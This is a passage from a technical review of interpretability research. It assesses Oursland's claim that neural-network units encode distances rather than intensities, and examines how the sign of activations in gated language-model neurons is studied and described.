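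Softmax responds to scale, although Oursland suggests that it might hide the effect of scaling by normalising the outputs. Logits of 2 and 1 give the first class a probability of 0.73, and logits of 20 and 10 give it 0.99995. The predicted class stays the same, but measuring the loss would have shown this change in probability.

He also finds it puzzling that accuracy drops when the scale is very small. An output bias would explain this. Suppose the hidden units contribute 10 and 8 to two logits whose biases are 0 and 0.1. At full scale, the logits are 10 and 8.1, so the network predicts the first class. At a scale of 1%, they are 0.1 and 0.18, so it predicts the second.

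### Why shifting does so much

If a ReLU unit is active before and after a shift of t, its activation changes by t. When all the active units stay active, the shifts add the same vector, V t, to the logits of every image. This favours some classes regardless of what the image shows. Units that the shift switches on or off add further errors.

A network with two hidden units can classify inputs as A or B under either reading. In an intensity network, the logits are h₁ for A and h₂ for B, so the larger activation determines the class. In a distance network, the logits are −h₁ and −h₂, so the smaller activation does. If h₁ is 6 and h₂ is 5, the intensity network predicts A and the distance network predicts B.

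| Activations | Intensity network | Distance network |
|---|---|---|
| Original: 6 and 5 | A | B |
| Doubled: 12 and 10 | A | B |
| Shifted by 1 and 3: 7 and 8 | B | A |

The shifts differ because Oursland sets them in proportion to each unit's range. Doubling the activations doesn't change either answer, but shifting them reverses both. A network that is robust to scaling but not to shifting could therefore be of either kind.

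At the largest positive shift, +100%, the scale is zero and each unit outputs a constant, so the network gives the same answer for every image. Both networks were right about 10% of the time, as any network would be at this shift.

Absolute-value units are more sensitive to the shift because it comes before the activation function. A shift of 1 turns a pre-activation of 3 into an activation of 4, but it turns −3 into 2. Before the shift, the unit output 3 in both cases, and the output layer learned its weights from those outputs. Oursland's explanation is that an absolute-value unit selects a single feature at its lowest point, and a shift makes it select another. Both explanations predict a steep fall in accuracy, but the first applies whether low or high activation marks the feature.

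### What clipping removes

Clipping is a better test than scaling because it destroys information by making all activations above the cap equal. But a cap at half the maximum affects few images. If a unit's pre-activations followed a normal distribution around zero, the largest of 60,000 values would be about 4.3 standard deviations above the mean, and only about 1.6% of images would exceed half of it.

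For absolute-value units, the cap also limits high activations only on the positive side, because it applies before the absolute value is taken. With a cap of 2, a pre-activation of 5 becomes 2, but a pre-activation of −5 passes through and becomes an activation of 5. Inputs with these two pre-activations used to produce the same activation, and now they produce different ones.

In the ReLU networks, a shift of −50% sets every activation in the lowest third of the range to zero, and accuracy falls to 72.90%. Clipping at 30% of the maximum removes the differences among all activations above that level, but accuracy falls only to 96.67%. These networks evidently depend more on differences among low and moderate activations than on differences among high ones.

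This finding is real and agrees with Oikarinen and Weng's result that a unit's top inputs account for only a small part of its effect. But the distance reading also requires zero to mark the best match. A fur detector whose activations are mostly low or moderate would give the same result.

### Statistical tests and a published review

Oursland describes the small changes under scaling and clipping as statistically insignificant, with p-values above 0.05. His tables list much smaller p-values for the ReLU networks, such as 3 × 10⁻⁹ for scaling to 10% and 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁶ for clipping at half the maximum. Even the unaltered ReLU network has a p-value of 6 × 10⁻¹⁷ in the clipping table, which supposedly compares each row with that same network. These p-values must come from some other comparison, so they can't support his claim, but the accuracies don't depend on them.

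Oursland also posted the study on Qeios, a platform that publishes reviews alongside papers. In *Review of: "Neural Networks Use Distance Metrics"* (Valle, 2025), the mathematician Marcos Eduardo Valle found the topic intriguing but asked for more rigour. Oursland had admitted that he could not rule out intensity because nobody had defined it precisely. Valle wrote that "distance metric" also needs a clearer definition, and that it was unclear how either concept related to the three kinds of change.

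Valle also found 128 hidden units in the code where the paper appears to specify 784, the number of pixels in an image. He could not find the value of r used in the experiments. Since r determines how large a 2% shift is, readers need it to judge whether such a shift is small. Finally, he doubted that results from one hidden layer support a general claim about neural networks.

### Forcing the outputs to be large or small

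The second study constrained the networks during training. Oursland tested six designs with 128 hidden units, again training each 20 times. Two were ordinary networks, called ReLU and Abs after their hidden activation function. The other four applied the same function again after the output layer's weighted sum, and two of those then reversed the sign.

The cross-entropy loss always rewards a large final output for the correct class. In ReLU2 and Abs2, the second activation function makes every output zero or positive, so the correct class needs the value furthest from zero. Oursland calls this an intensity representation. In ReLU2-Neg and Abs2-Neg, a fixed negation comes last, so the correct class needs the smallest value before it. He calls this a distance representation.

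He left out the output bias so that ReLU2 could not use it to turn a distance d into a large output, K − d. He also ran versions with the bias for comparison.

| Network | Value that the correct class needs before any final negation | Test accuracy without output bias (%) | Test accuracy with output bias (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | Largest | 96.62 ± 0.17 | 95.69 ± 0.17 |
| Abs | Largest | 95.87 ± 0.22 | 95.23 ± 0.16 |
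| ReLU2 | Largest | 56.31 ± 19.31 | 39.94 ± 18.84 |
| ReLU2-Neg | Smallest | 96.46 ± 0.17 | 94.92 ± 0.18 |
| Abs2 | Largest | 95.95 ± 0.17 | 95.38 ± 0.17 |
| Abs2-Neg | Smallest | 92.25 ± 2.07 | 90.53 ± 2.36 |

The numbers after the ± signs are standard deviations across runs. Oursland took the collapse of ReLU2 and the recovery of ReLU2-Neg as support for a bias toward distance representations. He acknowledged that the absolute-value networks complicate this conclusion.

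### Inconsistent figures

The accuracies without an output bias need some caution. In the discussion, Oursland gives ReLU2 an accuracy of 47.20% instead of 56.31%, and also gives lower figures for ReLU2-Neg (94.93%), Abs2 (95.35%) and Abs2-Neg (90.08%). The table of results after 5,000 steps has the same six accuracies and standard deviations as a later table labeled as 50,000 steps. In that later table, Oursland also labels five of the six networks as having a bias or gives them names that suggest it.

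The shared figures probably come from the longer runs. The November study trained the ordinary networks for 5,000 steps and got 95.61% for ReLU and 95.29% for Abs, which is close to the with-bias column above and about half a point to a point below the other column. The figures in the discussion also fit the shorter training. If the shared figures do come from the longer runs, the two columns differ in training length as well as in bias, and the fair comparison for ReLU2 is 47.20% without a bias against 39.94% with one.

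Some of the significance tests don't match the figures. Oursland reports no significant difference between ReLU and Abs (t = 1.14, p = 0.26), but their averages differ by 0.75 points, with standard deviations of about 0.2 over 20 runs each, which gives a t-statistic of about 12. He also calls ReLU2-Neg statistically comparable to ReLU while reporting p < 0.001, which indicates a significant difference.

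None of this affects the main pattern. ReLU2 fails badly in every version of the figures, and Abs2-Neg always does worse than Abs2.

### Dead output units

Many of ReLU2's output units are dead, meaning that their pre-activations are negative for every image. This is a simpler problem than an unsuitable representation. A ReLU outputs zero and passes no gradient when its pre-activation is negative, so training can't revive a dead unit directly. Oursland found that 33% of ReLU2's output units were permanently inactive and 53.5% were active on less than 5% of inputs.

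These figures roughly predict the accuracy. Each of the ten output units represents one digit, and each digit makes up about a tenth of the images. If 53.5% of the units never or almost never respond, and the network recognises the remaining digits well, it should get about 46.5% of the images right. Oursland reports an accuracy of 47.20% in the discussion.

He attributes the dead units to an imbalance in the data. For any output unit, 90% of the images belong to other classes, so most images push its value down. The count alone doesn't explain the failure, because the pushes differ in strength. If the network initially gives each class a probability of 0.1, an image of the unit's own class pushes it up with strength 0.9 and an image of another class pushes it down with strength 0.1, so nine images of other classes exactly balance one of its own.

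The imbalance arises because a ReLU passes back no gradient when its output is zero. In ReLU2, an output unit can no longer learn to recognise its class once it outputs zero for every image of that class. In ReLU2-Neg, the unit is supposed to output zero for those images, so the missing gradient does no harm. The unit stops learning only if it also outputs zero for every image of the other nine classes, which is much less likely.

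The runs with a bias support this explanation. If ReLU2 failed because it could not use distances, the bias should have helped by letting it compute K − d, but it didn't. A more direct test would replace the second ReLU with a leaky ReLU, which keeps a small slope below zero. The correct class would still need the largest output, but gradients could make an inactive unit active again. Oursland does not report this test.

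ReLU2-Neg's success is also less surprising than it looks, because the network can classify digits in nearly the same way as the unconstrained one. Its output is −ReLU(a), or min(0, −a), which is an ordinary logit with reversed weights and a ceiling at zero.

### The absolute-value networks

Absolute-value units can't die, because their slope is 1 or −1 everywhere except at zero. They are also the units for which Oursland's derivation of a Mahalanobis distance works exactly. If networks tend to learn distances, Abs2-Neg should therefore do better than Abs2, but it scores 3.7 points lower in the table, and its accuracy varies about twelve times as much between runs.

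Oursland explains this after the fact with a geometric argument. Each output unit's hyperplane in the 128-dimensional hidden space must pass through many points. He suggests that in Abs2-Neg, only one of those points can be the ideal centre of the correct class, so the rest are poor choices. In Abs2, the hyperplane can pass near the centres of any of the nine other classes in each dimension, which he counts as 9¹²⁸ possibilities. But the number of possible hyperplanes doesn't show that gradient descent finds a good one.

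Ordinary linear classification offers a simpler explanation. Abs2 can give the correct class a large positive value and keep the other classes near zero, so the second absolute value barely matters. Abs2-Neg has to place the correct class in a narrow band around zero, with all the other classes outside it. A class at the edge of the data is easier to separate with a single cut than to fit into such a band.

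More importantly, the constraints in this study apply to the output units. In all six networks, the hidden units feed a trainable linear layer, which can give any hidden activation a positive or negative weight. The accuracies are therefore weak evidence about how to read the hidden units, even if one accepts Oursland's interpretation of the outputs.

### Outputs that measure distance by design

To test his geometric explanation, Oursland replaced the output layer with OffsetL2. Each of its ten units measures the distance from the list of hidden activations h to a learned reference point μ:

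y = √((α₁(h₁ − μ₁))² + … + (α₁₂₈(h₁₂₈ − μ₁₂₈))²).

The learned weights α set how much each hidden unit counts. With two hidden units, activations of (5, 2), a reference point of (3, 1) and weights of (1, 2), the output is √(2² + 2²) ≈ 2.83.

Oursland trained each version for 50,000 steps, with and without a final negation. With the negation, an image should be close to the reference point of its own class. Without it, the image should be further from that point than from the points of the other classes. Oursland calls a point of this second kind an anti-centre.

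| Hidden activation function | Correct class furthest from its point (%) | Correct class nearest to its point (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 97.33 ± 0.13 | 97.36 ± 0.14 |
| Absolute value | 97.61 ± 0.07 | 97.56 ± 0.09 |

Oursland considers this a strong validation of his framework, because explicit distances remove the gap between the negated and ordinary versions and improve on the earlier networks. OffsetL2 beats the ordinary ReLU network by 0.7 points and the ordinary Abs network by 1.7. But it also has 2,560 trainable parameters, compared with 1,280 in the linear output layer, and can produce curved boundaries between classes. Showing that the distances caused the improvement would require a comparison with another output layer of the same size that can also produce curved boundaries.

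The comparison within each row is better controlled, because both versions have the same layer and the same number of parameters, and neither has dead outputs. It is also the closest either study comes to testing which end of the scale works better for a network. The differences are 0.03 and 0.05 points in opposite directions, so neither end shows an advantage in these networks.

### Training as inference over distances

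In December 2025, Oursland moved on from what networks represent to how they learn. He connected standard loss functions to expectation-maximisation, an algorithm for finding clusters in data. The algorithm first calculates each cluster's responsibility for each data point, which is the probability that the point came from that cluster. It then moves each cluster toward the points for which it has high responsibility, and repeats both steps.

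Oursland's central result is the identity given in the last section, ∂L/∂dⱼ = −rⱼ, where L is the log-sum-exp of the negative distances, log(exp(−d₁) + … + exp(−d_K)), and rⱼ is the responsibility of component j. The gradient of −L with respect to dⱼ is therefore +rⱼ, so gradient descent on −L reduces each distance in proportion to its component's responsibility. This is the same kind of weighted update that expectation-maximisation makes, but without a separate step to calculate the responsibilities. Oursland acknowledges that the formula is a special case of Fisher's identity, a classical result in statistics.

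If each distance is defined as the negative of its logit, dⱼ = −zⱼ, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to dⱼ for a labelled image is 1 − rⱼ for the correct class and −rⱼ for the others, where rⱼ is the responsibility of class j. If the responsibilities are 0.73 and 0.27 and the first class is correct, the gradients are 0.27 and −0.27, so training shortens the first distance and lengthens the second.

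The theorem assumes the sign that the distance interpretation depends on. Using exp(−d) rather than exp(z) assumes that a small value, not a large one, means a good match. Labels justify the choice of sign at the output, where a large logit means a probable class.

The identity doesn't extend to hidden units, because their gradients also depend on their outgoing weights. Suppose the network gives "dog" a probability of 0.7 and "car" a probability of 0.3. For the unit with weights of 3 to "dog" and −2 to "car", the gradient with respect to its activation is (0.7 − 1)·3 + 0.3·(−2) = −1.5 if the photograph shows a dog, and 0.7·3 + (0.3 − 1)·(−2) = 3.5 if it shows a car. Neither number can be a responsibility, because responsibilities lie between 0 and 1.

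Oursland sets a similar limit for attention, where a softmax inside the network determines how much each token contributes. Training raises a token's score if its contribution helps the final prediction more than the current weighted average does. The gradient therefore depends on how useful each token is to the prediction and doesn't show which token is closest in any statistical sense.

### A model built from the theory

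In *Deriving Decoder-Free Sparse Autoencoders from First Principles* (January 2026), Oursland trained a single layer of 64 ReLU units on MNIST without labels, treating each unit's output as a distance dⱼ and minimising −log Σ exp(−dⱼ). The paper adopts "lower distance means better match" as a convention.

This loss has a trivial solution in which every unit outputs zero for every image, making every distance as small as it can be. With the loss alone, all 64 units died, as the theory predicted. Mixture models avoid the equivalent problem with a term that penalises clusters for shrinking. Oursland added two penalties to play that role, one against units whose output hardly varies and another against correlation between units. With both, no units died.

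A simple classifier trained on the 64 outputs reached an accuracy of 93.4%, compared with 90.3% on the outputs of a standard sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to reconstruct its input from a limited number of active units. This shows that the loss can produce useful features. But the classifier can give each feature a positive or negative weight, so we can't tell from its accuracy whether a high or low output marks a match.

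The model's statistics are a problem for the convention that an output of zero means a perfect match. On average, 17.2 of the 64 units are active for an image, so about 47 output zero. Under the convention, those 47 units all match the image perfectly and share the responsibility for it equally. The reported entropy of the responsibilities, a measure of how widely they are spread, is 3.85, which is the entropy of an equal split among 47 units (the natural logarithm of 47).

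Yet the paper describes the model as sparse because each input "activates only a few components", which specialise in particular regions of the data. That description treats the 17 active units as the informative ones, which fits the intensity reading, but on the distance reading they are the units that don't match the image. Oursland noticed in 2024 that distances fit badly with sparse layers, and his later model has the same problem.

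The weight patterns could help settle whether the units measure intensity or distance. If zero marks a match, a unit for the digit 3 should have negative weights along the strokes of the 3, so that an image of a 3 drives its output to zero. The paper describes digit shapes of one sign surrounded by weights of the opposite sign, but doesn't say which sign the strokes have.

### Evidence from larger networks

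Oursland's tests all use MNIST and at most one hidden layer before the output. The January paper lists deeper networks, larger datasets and the activations of language models as untested. Two other studies come closer to showing whether his claim holds at a larger scale, though neither tests it directly.

*Harmonic Loss Trains Interpretable AI Models* (Baek, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model with distances built into its output layer. Each token has a learned point, and the model gives the token a probability proportional to 1/dⁿ, where d is the distance from the last hidden layer's activations to that point and n is a fixed exponent. With n = 2 and only two tokens, at distances 1 and 2, the probabilities would be 0.8 and 0.2. A version of GPT-2 with 128 million parameters reached a validation loss of 3.146 with this layer and 3.159 with the usual one.

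The two versions used different learning rates, so the small gap between them may not come from using distances. On MNIST, a network with no hidden layer did about equally well with either output (92.49% and 92.50%), but the distance version's weights looked like images of the digits. Baek and colleagues show that distance outputs work in a language model and can make output weights easier to interpret. The hidden units in their GPT-2 are still ordinary, and nothing in the design forces them to measure distances.

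Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, looked for hidden units in image classifiers whose activation falls when a concept is present. They say such a unit encodes the concept's absence. For each unit in the last layer before the output, they took the 100 images that activated it most and pasted a small patch into a random corner of each. The patch was either random, one that activated the unit strongly, or one that activated it least.

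| Network | No patch | Random patch | Strongly activating patch | Least activating patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 2.98 | 2.68 | 3.88 | 0.94 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| ViT-B/16 | −0.14 | −0.18 | −0.17 | −0.24 |

In the first two networks, the least activating patches reduced average activation by more than two thirds, while random patches reduced it by about a tenth. The effect was weaker in ViT-B/16, a transformer, where random patches caused 0.04 of the 0.10 drop. Many units therefore carry information about what is missing from an image, which a search for their strongest inputs would not reveal.

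Hesse and colleagues examined the units that mattered most for particular classes and repeatedly found units that encoded both the presence of some features and the absence of others. One unit responded to features of Border Collies and was suppressed by features of Leonbergers, another dog breed. Its activation resembles a score for one class against another, the statistical form of intensity, more than a distance from a single prototype. If the unit only measured distance from a Leonberger, there would be no particular reason for it to respond more strongly to Border Collies than to cars. Their method assumes that a low activation means suppression, and they warn that with symmetric activation functions it is unclear whether positive or negative activations encode an absence.

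## What negative values do in language-model neurons

Hesse and colleagues could not say what a low activation means for units that can take strongly negative values. The gated neurons in current language models are such units.

Such a neuron has gate weights g, input weights u and output weights v. Its activation is h = f(g·x)·(u·x), where x is the normalised residual stream. The neuron adds h·v to the stream, so it adds a multiple of v when h is positive and subtracts one when h is negative. The table shows the four possible sign combinations when f is SiLU.

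| g·x | u·x | Gate after SiLU | Activation | Effect on the residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 1.76 | 5.28 | adds v strongly |
| 2 | −3 | 1.76 | −5.28 | subtracts v strongly |
| −2 | 3 | −0.24 | −0.72 | subtracts v weakly |
| −2 | −3 | −0.24 | 0.72 | adds v weakly |

SiLU never falls below about −0.28, so when the gate is negative, the activation's magnitude is at most about 0.28 times that of u·x. There is no such limit when the gate is positive.

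*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) classifies neurons by their output weights. A prediction neuron strongly raises the logits of a few tokens, and a suppression neuron strongly lowers them. GPT-2's neurons have no gate and use GELU, whose output never goes below −0.17, so the label describes almost everything the neuron does to the logits.

For a gated neuron, the label is correct for only one sign of the activation. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) describes a neuron in the open language model OLMo-7B that promotes the token "when" if its activation is negative and suppresses it if the activation is positive. The label also depends on an arbitrary choice of sign, because negating both u and v changes the label from prediction to suppression without changing the network's function.

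### Which signs in the weights carry meaning

Gerstner and Schütze asked whether neurons write the same direction to the residual stream that they read from it. They compared each neuron's three weight vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite ones.

Negating both u and v leaves cos(u, v) unchanged but reverses the signs of cos(g, v) and cos(g, u). The sign of cos(u, v) is therefore a property of the neuron, while the other two signs are meaningful only as a product, which the negation doesn't change. Gerstner and Schütze accordingly define six classes using the sign of cos(u, v) and the absolute value of cos(g, v), with a threshold of 0.5.

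| | Gate and output aligned: \|cos(g, v)\| above 0.5 | Gate and output not aligned |
|---|---|---|
| cos(u, v) above 0.5 | Enrichment | Conditional enrichment |
| cos(u, v) between −0.5 and 0.5 | Proportional change | Orthogonal output |
| cos(u, v) below −0.5 | Depletion | Conditional depletion |

Suppose a direction in the residual stream represents the prediction that the next token is "review". When the stream contains this direction, an enrichment neuron adds more of it and a depletion neuron removes some.

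In the conditional classes, the gate responds to something else, such as whether a verb should come next. When that condition holds, a conditional enrichment neuron strengthens any signal along the "review" direction, whether it is evidence for or against "review", and a conditional depletion neuron weakens it. When the gate is slightly negative, both kinds of neuron weakly do the opposite.

In a proportional change neuron, the gate and output both lie along the "review" direction, while u reads a different direction, and the value it reads determines how much "review" the neuron adds or subtracts. An orthogonal output neuron writes to a direction that it doesn't read.

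Depletion is different from the distance reading, though the two may sound alike. In one of Gerstner and Schütze's conditional depletion neurons, also in OLMo-7B, the gate and input weights both detect that "these" is not already predicted, and they also detect predictions such as "today" and "nowadays". One could describe a high activation as "far from *these*" or as "close to *nowadays*". Yet a high activation raises the logit for "these", presumably because "these days" would fit. If the model used the activation as a distance from "these", a high value would lower that logit.

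### Strengthening in early layers and removing in late ones

Gerstner and Schütze applied the classification to 12 models from the Gemma, Llama, OLMo, Mistral, Qwen and Yi families. In every model, the median of cos(u, v) is positive in the early-middle layers and negative at the end. Neurons in the early-middle layers thus tend to strengthen what they read, while neurons in the last layers tend to remove it.

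At the 0.5 threshold, a quarter of the neurons in Llama-3.2-3B write to a direction they also read. The share reaches half in layers 7 to 11. More than 80% of these neurons are conditional enrichment neurons. The few in late layers are often depletion or proportional change neurons.

Gerstner and Schütze suggest that the early neurons add related facts to a concept, such as "Dublin" to "Ireland", and that the late ones clear away what isn't needed to predict the next token. They had not yet tested this hypothesis by removing either kind of neuron. The threshold puts three quarters of Llama's neurons in the orthogonal output class, although many of those lean toward enrichment. The median is better evidence for the trend than the class counts because it doesn't depend on the threshold.

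For most neurons, g and u are nearly perpendicular. Gerstner and Schütze found several cases in which both still check for the same concept, which they call double checking. For example, if g = (1, 0) and u = (0, 1), each has a cosine of 0.71 with the concept direction (1, 1). The activation is strongly positive only if both coordinates are positive, a narrower condition than either check alone. An input of (1, −1) passes the g check but fails the u check, and its activation is −0.73, as far from zero as the 0.73 at (1, 1). A negative value can therefore mean that the evidence is mixed, rather than that the concept is absent or its opposite is present.

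The layer trend does not hold for neurons without a gate. Oh, Ahn and Yu (2026), in *Reader-Writer Coupling in Transformer MLPs*, trained language models with ordinary GELU neurons and compared each neuron's output vector with the direction that raises its activation. In their models with 405 million parameters, the two were more than 90 degrees apart for 83.2% of neurons, up from half at the start of training. So most neurons remove some of what activates them. The neurons that strengthen it appear mainly in the later layers.

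The models learn this preference from text. The strongest pairs became opposed within the first few percent of training, but not when Oh and colleagues trained on the same tokens in random order. When they reversed the output vectors of the opposed neurons, the model's predictions shifted toward common tokens. They do not know why training produces this arrangement.

Neither pattern determines what a high activation means. When a GELU neuron's input and output weights point in opposite directions, its activation still rises as the input moves along the input weights w, as the intensity reading requires. The neuron then subtracts that direction from the residual stream.

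Oh and colleagues also point out that classifying gated neurons by their weights can be misleading. If the gate is usually a little below zero, the neuron's average effect can be the opposite of what its weights u and v suggest, so it is important to know how often each sign combination occurs.

### The "again" neuron

In *GLUScope*, Gerstner and Schütze (2026) introduced a tool that counts how often each of the four sign combinations occurs in each neuron and shows the texts with the strongest activations for each combination. They ran OLMo-7B on about 20 million tokens of text like its training data.

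One study found a strong negative correlation between cos(u, v) and how often a neuron's gate is positive. Neurons whose weights suggest that they strengthen what they read therefore tend to have negative gates more often than other neurons do. When the gate is negative, neurons in the conditional enrichment class slightly weaken what they read instead.

Their main example is neuron 31.9634, which is neuron 9634 in the last of the model's 32 layers. Its output vector points toward "again" and a few similar tokens, so a positive activation makes "again" more likely. Its gate and input weights both point away from "again".

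| Gate pre-activation | Linear term u·x | Share of tokens | Most extreme activation | What the strongest examples have in common | Effect on "again" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | } 15% together with the third row | 3.48 | No obvious pattern | Raises it |
| Positive | Negative | 67.7% | −5.12 | Next token is usually an adverb such as "meanwhile", "instead" or "later" | Lowers it |
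| Negative | Positive | (see first row) | not reported | No obvious pattern | Lowers it weakly |
| Negative | Negative | 17.34% | at most 1.58 | "Again" is the next token or a plausible one | Raises it |

The examples with both terms negative are the easiest to interpret. They often occur on the token "once", as in "once again". Both terms are negative because the residual stream already favors "again" as the next token. Their product is positive, so the neuron adds slightly more of "again".

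These examples would not appear in a list of the strongest positive activations, which would be filled with texts in which both terms are positive. The strongest activation, 3.48, is on the word "door", followed by "often", and the second strongest is on the end of "volcanoes", followed by "body". The "meanwhile" cases would appear in a list of the most negative activations, but finding "once again" requires separating the positive activations by the sign of the gate.

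A simplified neuron shows how opposite inputs can produce activations of the same sign. Let t measure how strongly the stream predicts "again", and let g·x and u·x both equal −t. The activation is then SiLU(−t)·(−t), which is 3.52 at t = −2, zero at t = 0 and 0.48 at t = 2. It is positive whether the stream points toward "again" or away from it, but larger when the stream points away.

This neuron's activation doesn't rise or fall consistently with the evidence for "again", so it can't be read as either an intensity or a distance. The activation determines how much of the "again" direction the neuron adds, but it is unclear what in the input causes the neuron to activate this way.

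The weights alone also poorly predict how often each case occurs. The cosine between the gate and input weights has an absolute value of about 0.72. If inputs were spread evenly in all directions, the two terms would have the same sign about 75% of the time. But they have opposite signs for at least 67.7% of tokens, so the inputs must be far from evenly spread.

This neuron is also an example of the sign symmetry. In their 2025 paper, Gerstner and Schütze describe it with the signs of u and v reversed, so the output vector points away from "again", the "meanwhile" cases have positive activations, and the "once again" cases have weak negative ones. Both descriptions are correct, but a list of top positive activations would show "meanwhile" under their convention and no pattern under the other. The "once again" cases would not stand out in either list.

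### Removing negative gate values

The "again" neuron shows that small activations from a negative gate can be interpretable, but not how much a model depends on them. *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax* (Kong, Ning and colleagues, 2025) tests this dependence by replacing the gate pre-activation a = g·x of selected neurons with max(a, 0), so that each outputs zero whenever a is negative.

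This change leaves large negative activations as they are, because they come from a positive gate and a negative linear term. In the "again" neuron, it would remove the "once again" cases and leave the activation of −5.12 unchanged.

Kong and colleagues selected the 1% of neurons in each layer (about 143 in Llama-3.1-8B) whose gate pre-activations deviated most from a bell curve. They measured this with the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how far the values would have to move to form a bell curve. These neurons tend to produce very different values for similar inputs.

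The experiment had two controls. The first made the same change to a random 1% of neurons. The second changed the neurons whose values were distributed most like a bell curve, using enough of them to raise perplexity as much as the original 1% had. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so a higher value means worse predictions. Matching the original increase took roughly 35% to 40% of the neurons in Llama, 50% in Mistral 7B and 20% in Qwen3 8B.

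To test grammar, Kong and colleagues used pairs of sentences that differ in one detail, where only one sentence is grammatical. The model is right if it gives that sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. The pairs come from TSE, which covers three kinds of dependency, including subject-verb agreement, and BLiMP, which covers a broader range of constructions.

| Model and test | Unchanged (%) | 1% selected (%) | Perplexity-matched (%) | 1% random (%) |
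|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, TSE | 84.4 | 55.2 | 85.9 | 84.1 |
| Mistral, TSE | 84.6 | 54.6 | 87.2 | 84.5 |
| Qwen, TSE | 84.8 | 78.6 | 82.4 | 84.7 |
| Llama, BLiMP | 81.2 | 77.5 | 81.5 | 81.1 |
| Mistral, BLiMP | 83.3 | 77.9 | 82.8 | 83.2 |
| Qwen, BLiMP | 82.5 | 80.6 | 81.3 | 82.4 |

On TSE, Llama and Mistral fell almost to chance. The losses on BLiMP were much smaller, between 2 and 5 points. The change mostly harmed Llama's predictions of determiners, auxiliaries, particles and punctuation, rather than nouns or verbs. The first few layers mattered most.

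Kong and colleagues also ran eight tests of reasoning, science and reading comprehension. In Llama, accuracy fell by about 4 points on average with the selected neurons and by about 11 with the perplexity-matched ones, the reverse of the pattern for grammar. In Mistral, it fell by about 1 and 8 points respectively. In Qwen, however, the loss was slightly larger with the selected neurons (2.0 points against 1.7), as it was for grammar, so the evidence that they specialise in grammar comes mainly from Llama and Mistral.

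The perplexity-matched control makes the result convincing. Without it, the loss of grammar could simply have meant that the model had become worse at everything. In Llama and Mistral at least, SiLU's small negative values carry information that the model needs for grammar, and treating SiLU as ReLU would miss that information.

### The sign-flip control

In a further test, Kong and colleagues made the negative SiLU outputs positive without changing their size. Doing this to the top 2% of neurons raised perplexity from 6.50 to 2,277. They conclude that the sign of these values matters, not only their size.

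Part of the damage comes from the size of the change. Turning −0.24 into 0.24 moves the value twice as far as setting it to zero. But zeroing the same share of neurons at most roughly doubled perplexity, which adds about 0.7 to the loss, while the flip added about 5.9. Even if the loss grew with the square of the change, the flip would add only about 2.8.

The result is consistent with the symmetry of gated neurons. Negating u and v together would have left perplexity at exactly 6.50, but Kong and colleagues flipped only the negative part of the gate and left the output weights unchanged. No new output weights could have undone the change, because the changed gate gives 0.24 both for a pre-activation of −2 and for a small positive one.

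### Negative values and distance

Kong and colleagues show that a model uses differences among negative pre-activations, but their results do not support the distance reading, which also requires a value that marks the best match. Setting a negative gate value to zero could harm grammar either by removing information, if the negative value marked the presence of a determiner, or by creating false matches, if zero marked a match.

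One neuron in Pythia 1.4B, a GELU model, gave some pairs of tokens very different pre-activations even though their inputs were similar. In eight of the ten most separated pairs, both pre-activations were negative. One pair was "for" and "the". The neuron distinguishes the two words, but this doesn't make either one a prototype.

GELU also changes the order of negative values. A pre-activation of −0.75 gives an activation of −0.17, but −3 gives −0.004. An activation close to zero can come from a pre-activation close to zero or from one far below it. The intensity and distance readings both depend on the order of values, so for a GELU or SiLU unit it matters whether they refer to the pre-activation or the activation.

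Kong and colleagues found that removing the negative values did more harm in layers with more of these negative pairs. They warn against reading much into this correlation, because setting all negative values to zero erases the difference within such a pair by design.

### How automatic descriptions handle sign

In October 2024, Choi and colleagues at the research organisation Transluce published 917,504 descriptions of the neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one for each neuron's strongest positive activations and one for its strongest negative activations. To produce each description, one language model reads 10 to 20 excerpts that cause such activations and proposes 25 candidates. A second model uses each candidate to predict activations on 20 new excerpts of the same kind and 5 random ones. The published description is the candidate that gives the best predictions.

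The sign of a gated neuron is arbitrary, but this doesn't matter if a method describes both the positive and negative ends. Negating u and v would only swap the two descriptions. A method that describes only the positive end would give a different account of the same neuron after the flip.

But two descriptions are not enough for a neuron like "again", whose positive activations have two different causes. The list of top excerpts would mostly show the cause that produces larger activations. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their descriptions don't represent a neuron's whole range. They sometimes found that the behaviour they wanted to explain depended on less extreme activations.

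Several later projects also treat a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) includes the sign in the neuron's name, as in L13/N9823+ for the word "that" in definitions and L21/N5779− for "a" or "those" before certain tokens. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* gives a separate description for each sign, based on the gate and input weights instead of example texts. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the internals of language models, added a display of both positive and negative activations for a small model that OpenAI trained to write Python code.

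*NeuronScope* addresses the related problem of neurons with several meanings. It generates explanations from texts with high activations, breaks the explanations into single ideas, groups these by meaning and refines the resulting descriptions. This could in principle separate two causes of positive activation. But it may miss a cause that produces only small activations, because it starts from texts with high ones.

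*Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct* (2026) uses Transluce's neuron descriptions to study how the model reasons about ethics. In the system it relies on, a language model shortens the descriptions, and software groups neurons with similar descriptions and titles each group. According to the paper, nobody tests these titles against the neurons' activations. An error about what an activation means can therefore pass from a neuron's description into a claim about the model's moral reasoning.

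Among these tools, only GLUScope separates all four sign combinations. It shows 16 texts for each combination but leaves the interpretation to the user. Collecting the data for one model took about five days on a single GPU. Neither its texts nor Transluce's descriptions show how later layers use an activation. Choi and colleagues list this as a limitation of their method, which describes what a neuron responds to but not how the model reaches its decisions.

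## The sign of dictionary features and of unsupervised probes

The "again" neuron can have a positive activation for two unrelated reasons. Single neurons often mix meanings like this, so many researchers look instead for directions in a layer's activations that each stand for one concept. Some methods for finding these directions fix the sign by convention, while others leave it arbitrary, as it is for a tanh or gated unit.

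### Codes that cannot be negative

A common tool for finding such directions is the sparse autoencoder, the type of network that Oursland compared his MNIST model with. For an activation vector x from one layer, it computes

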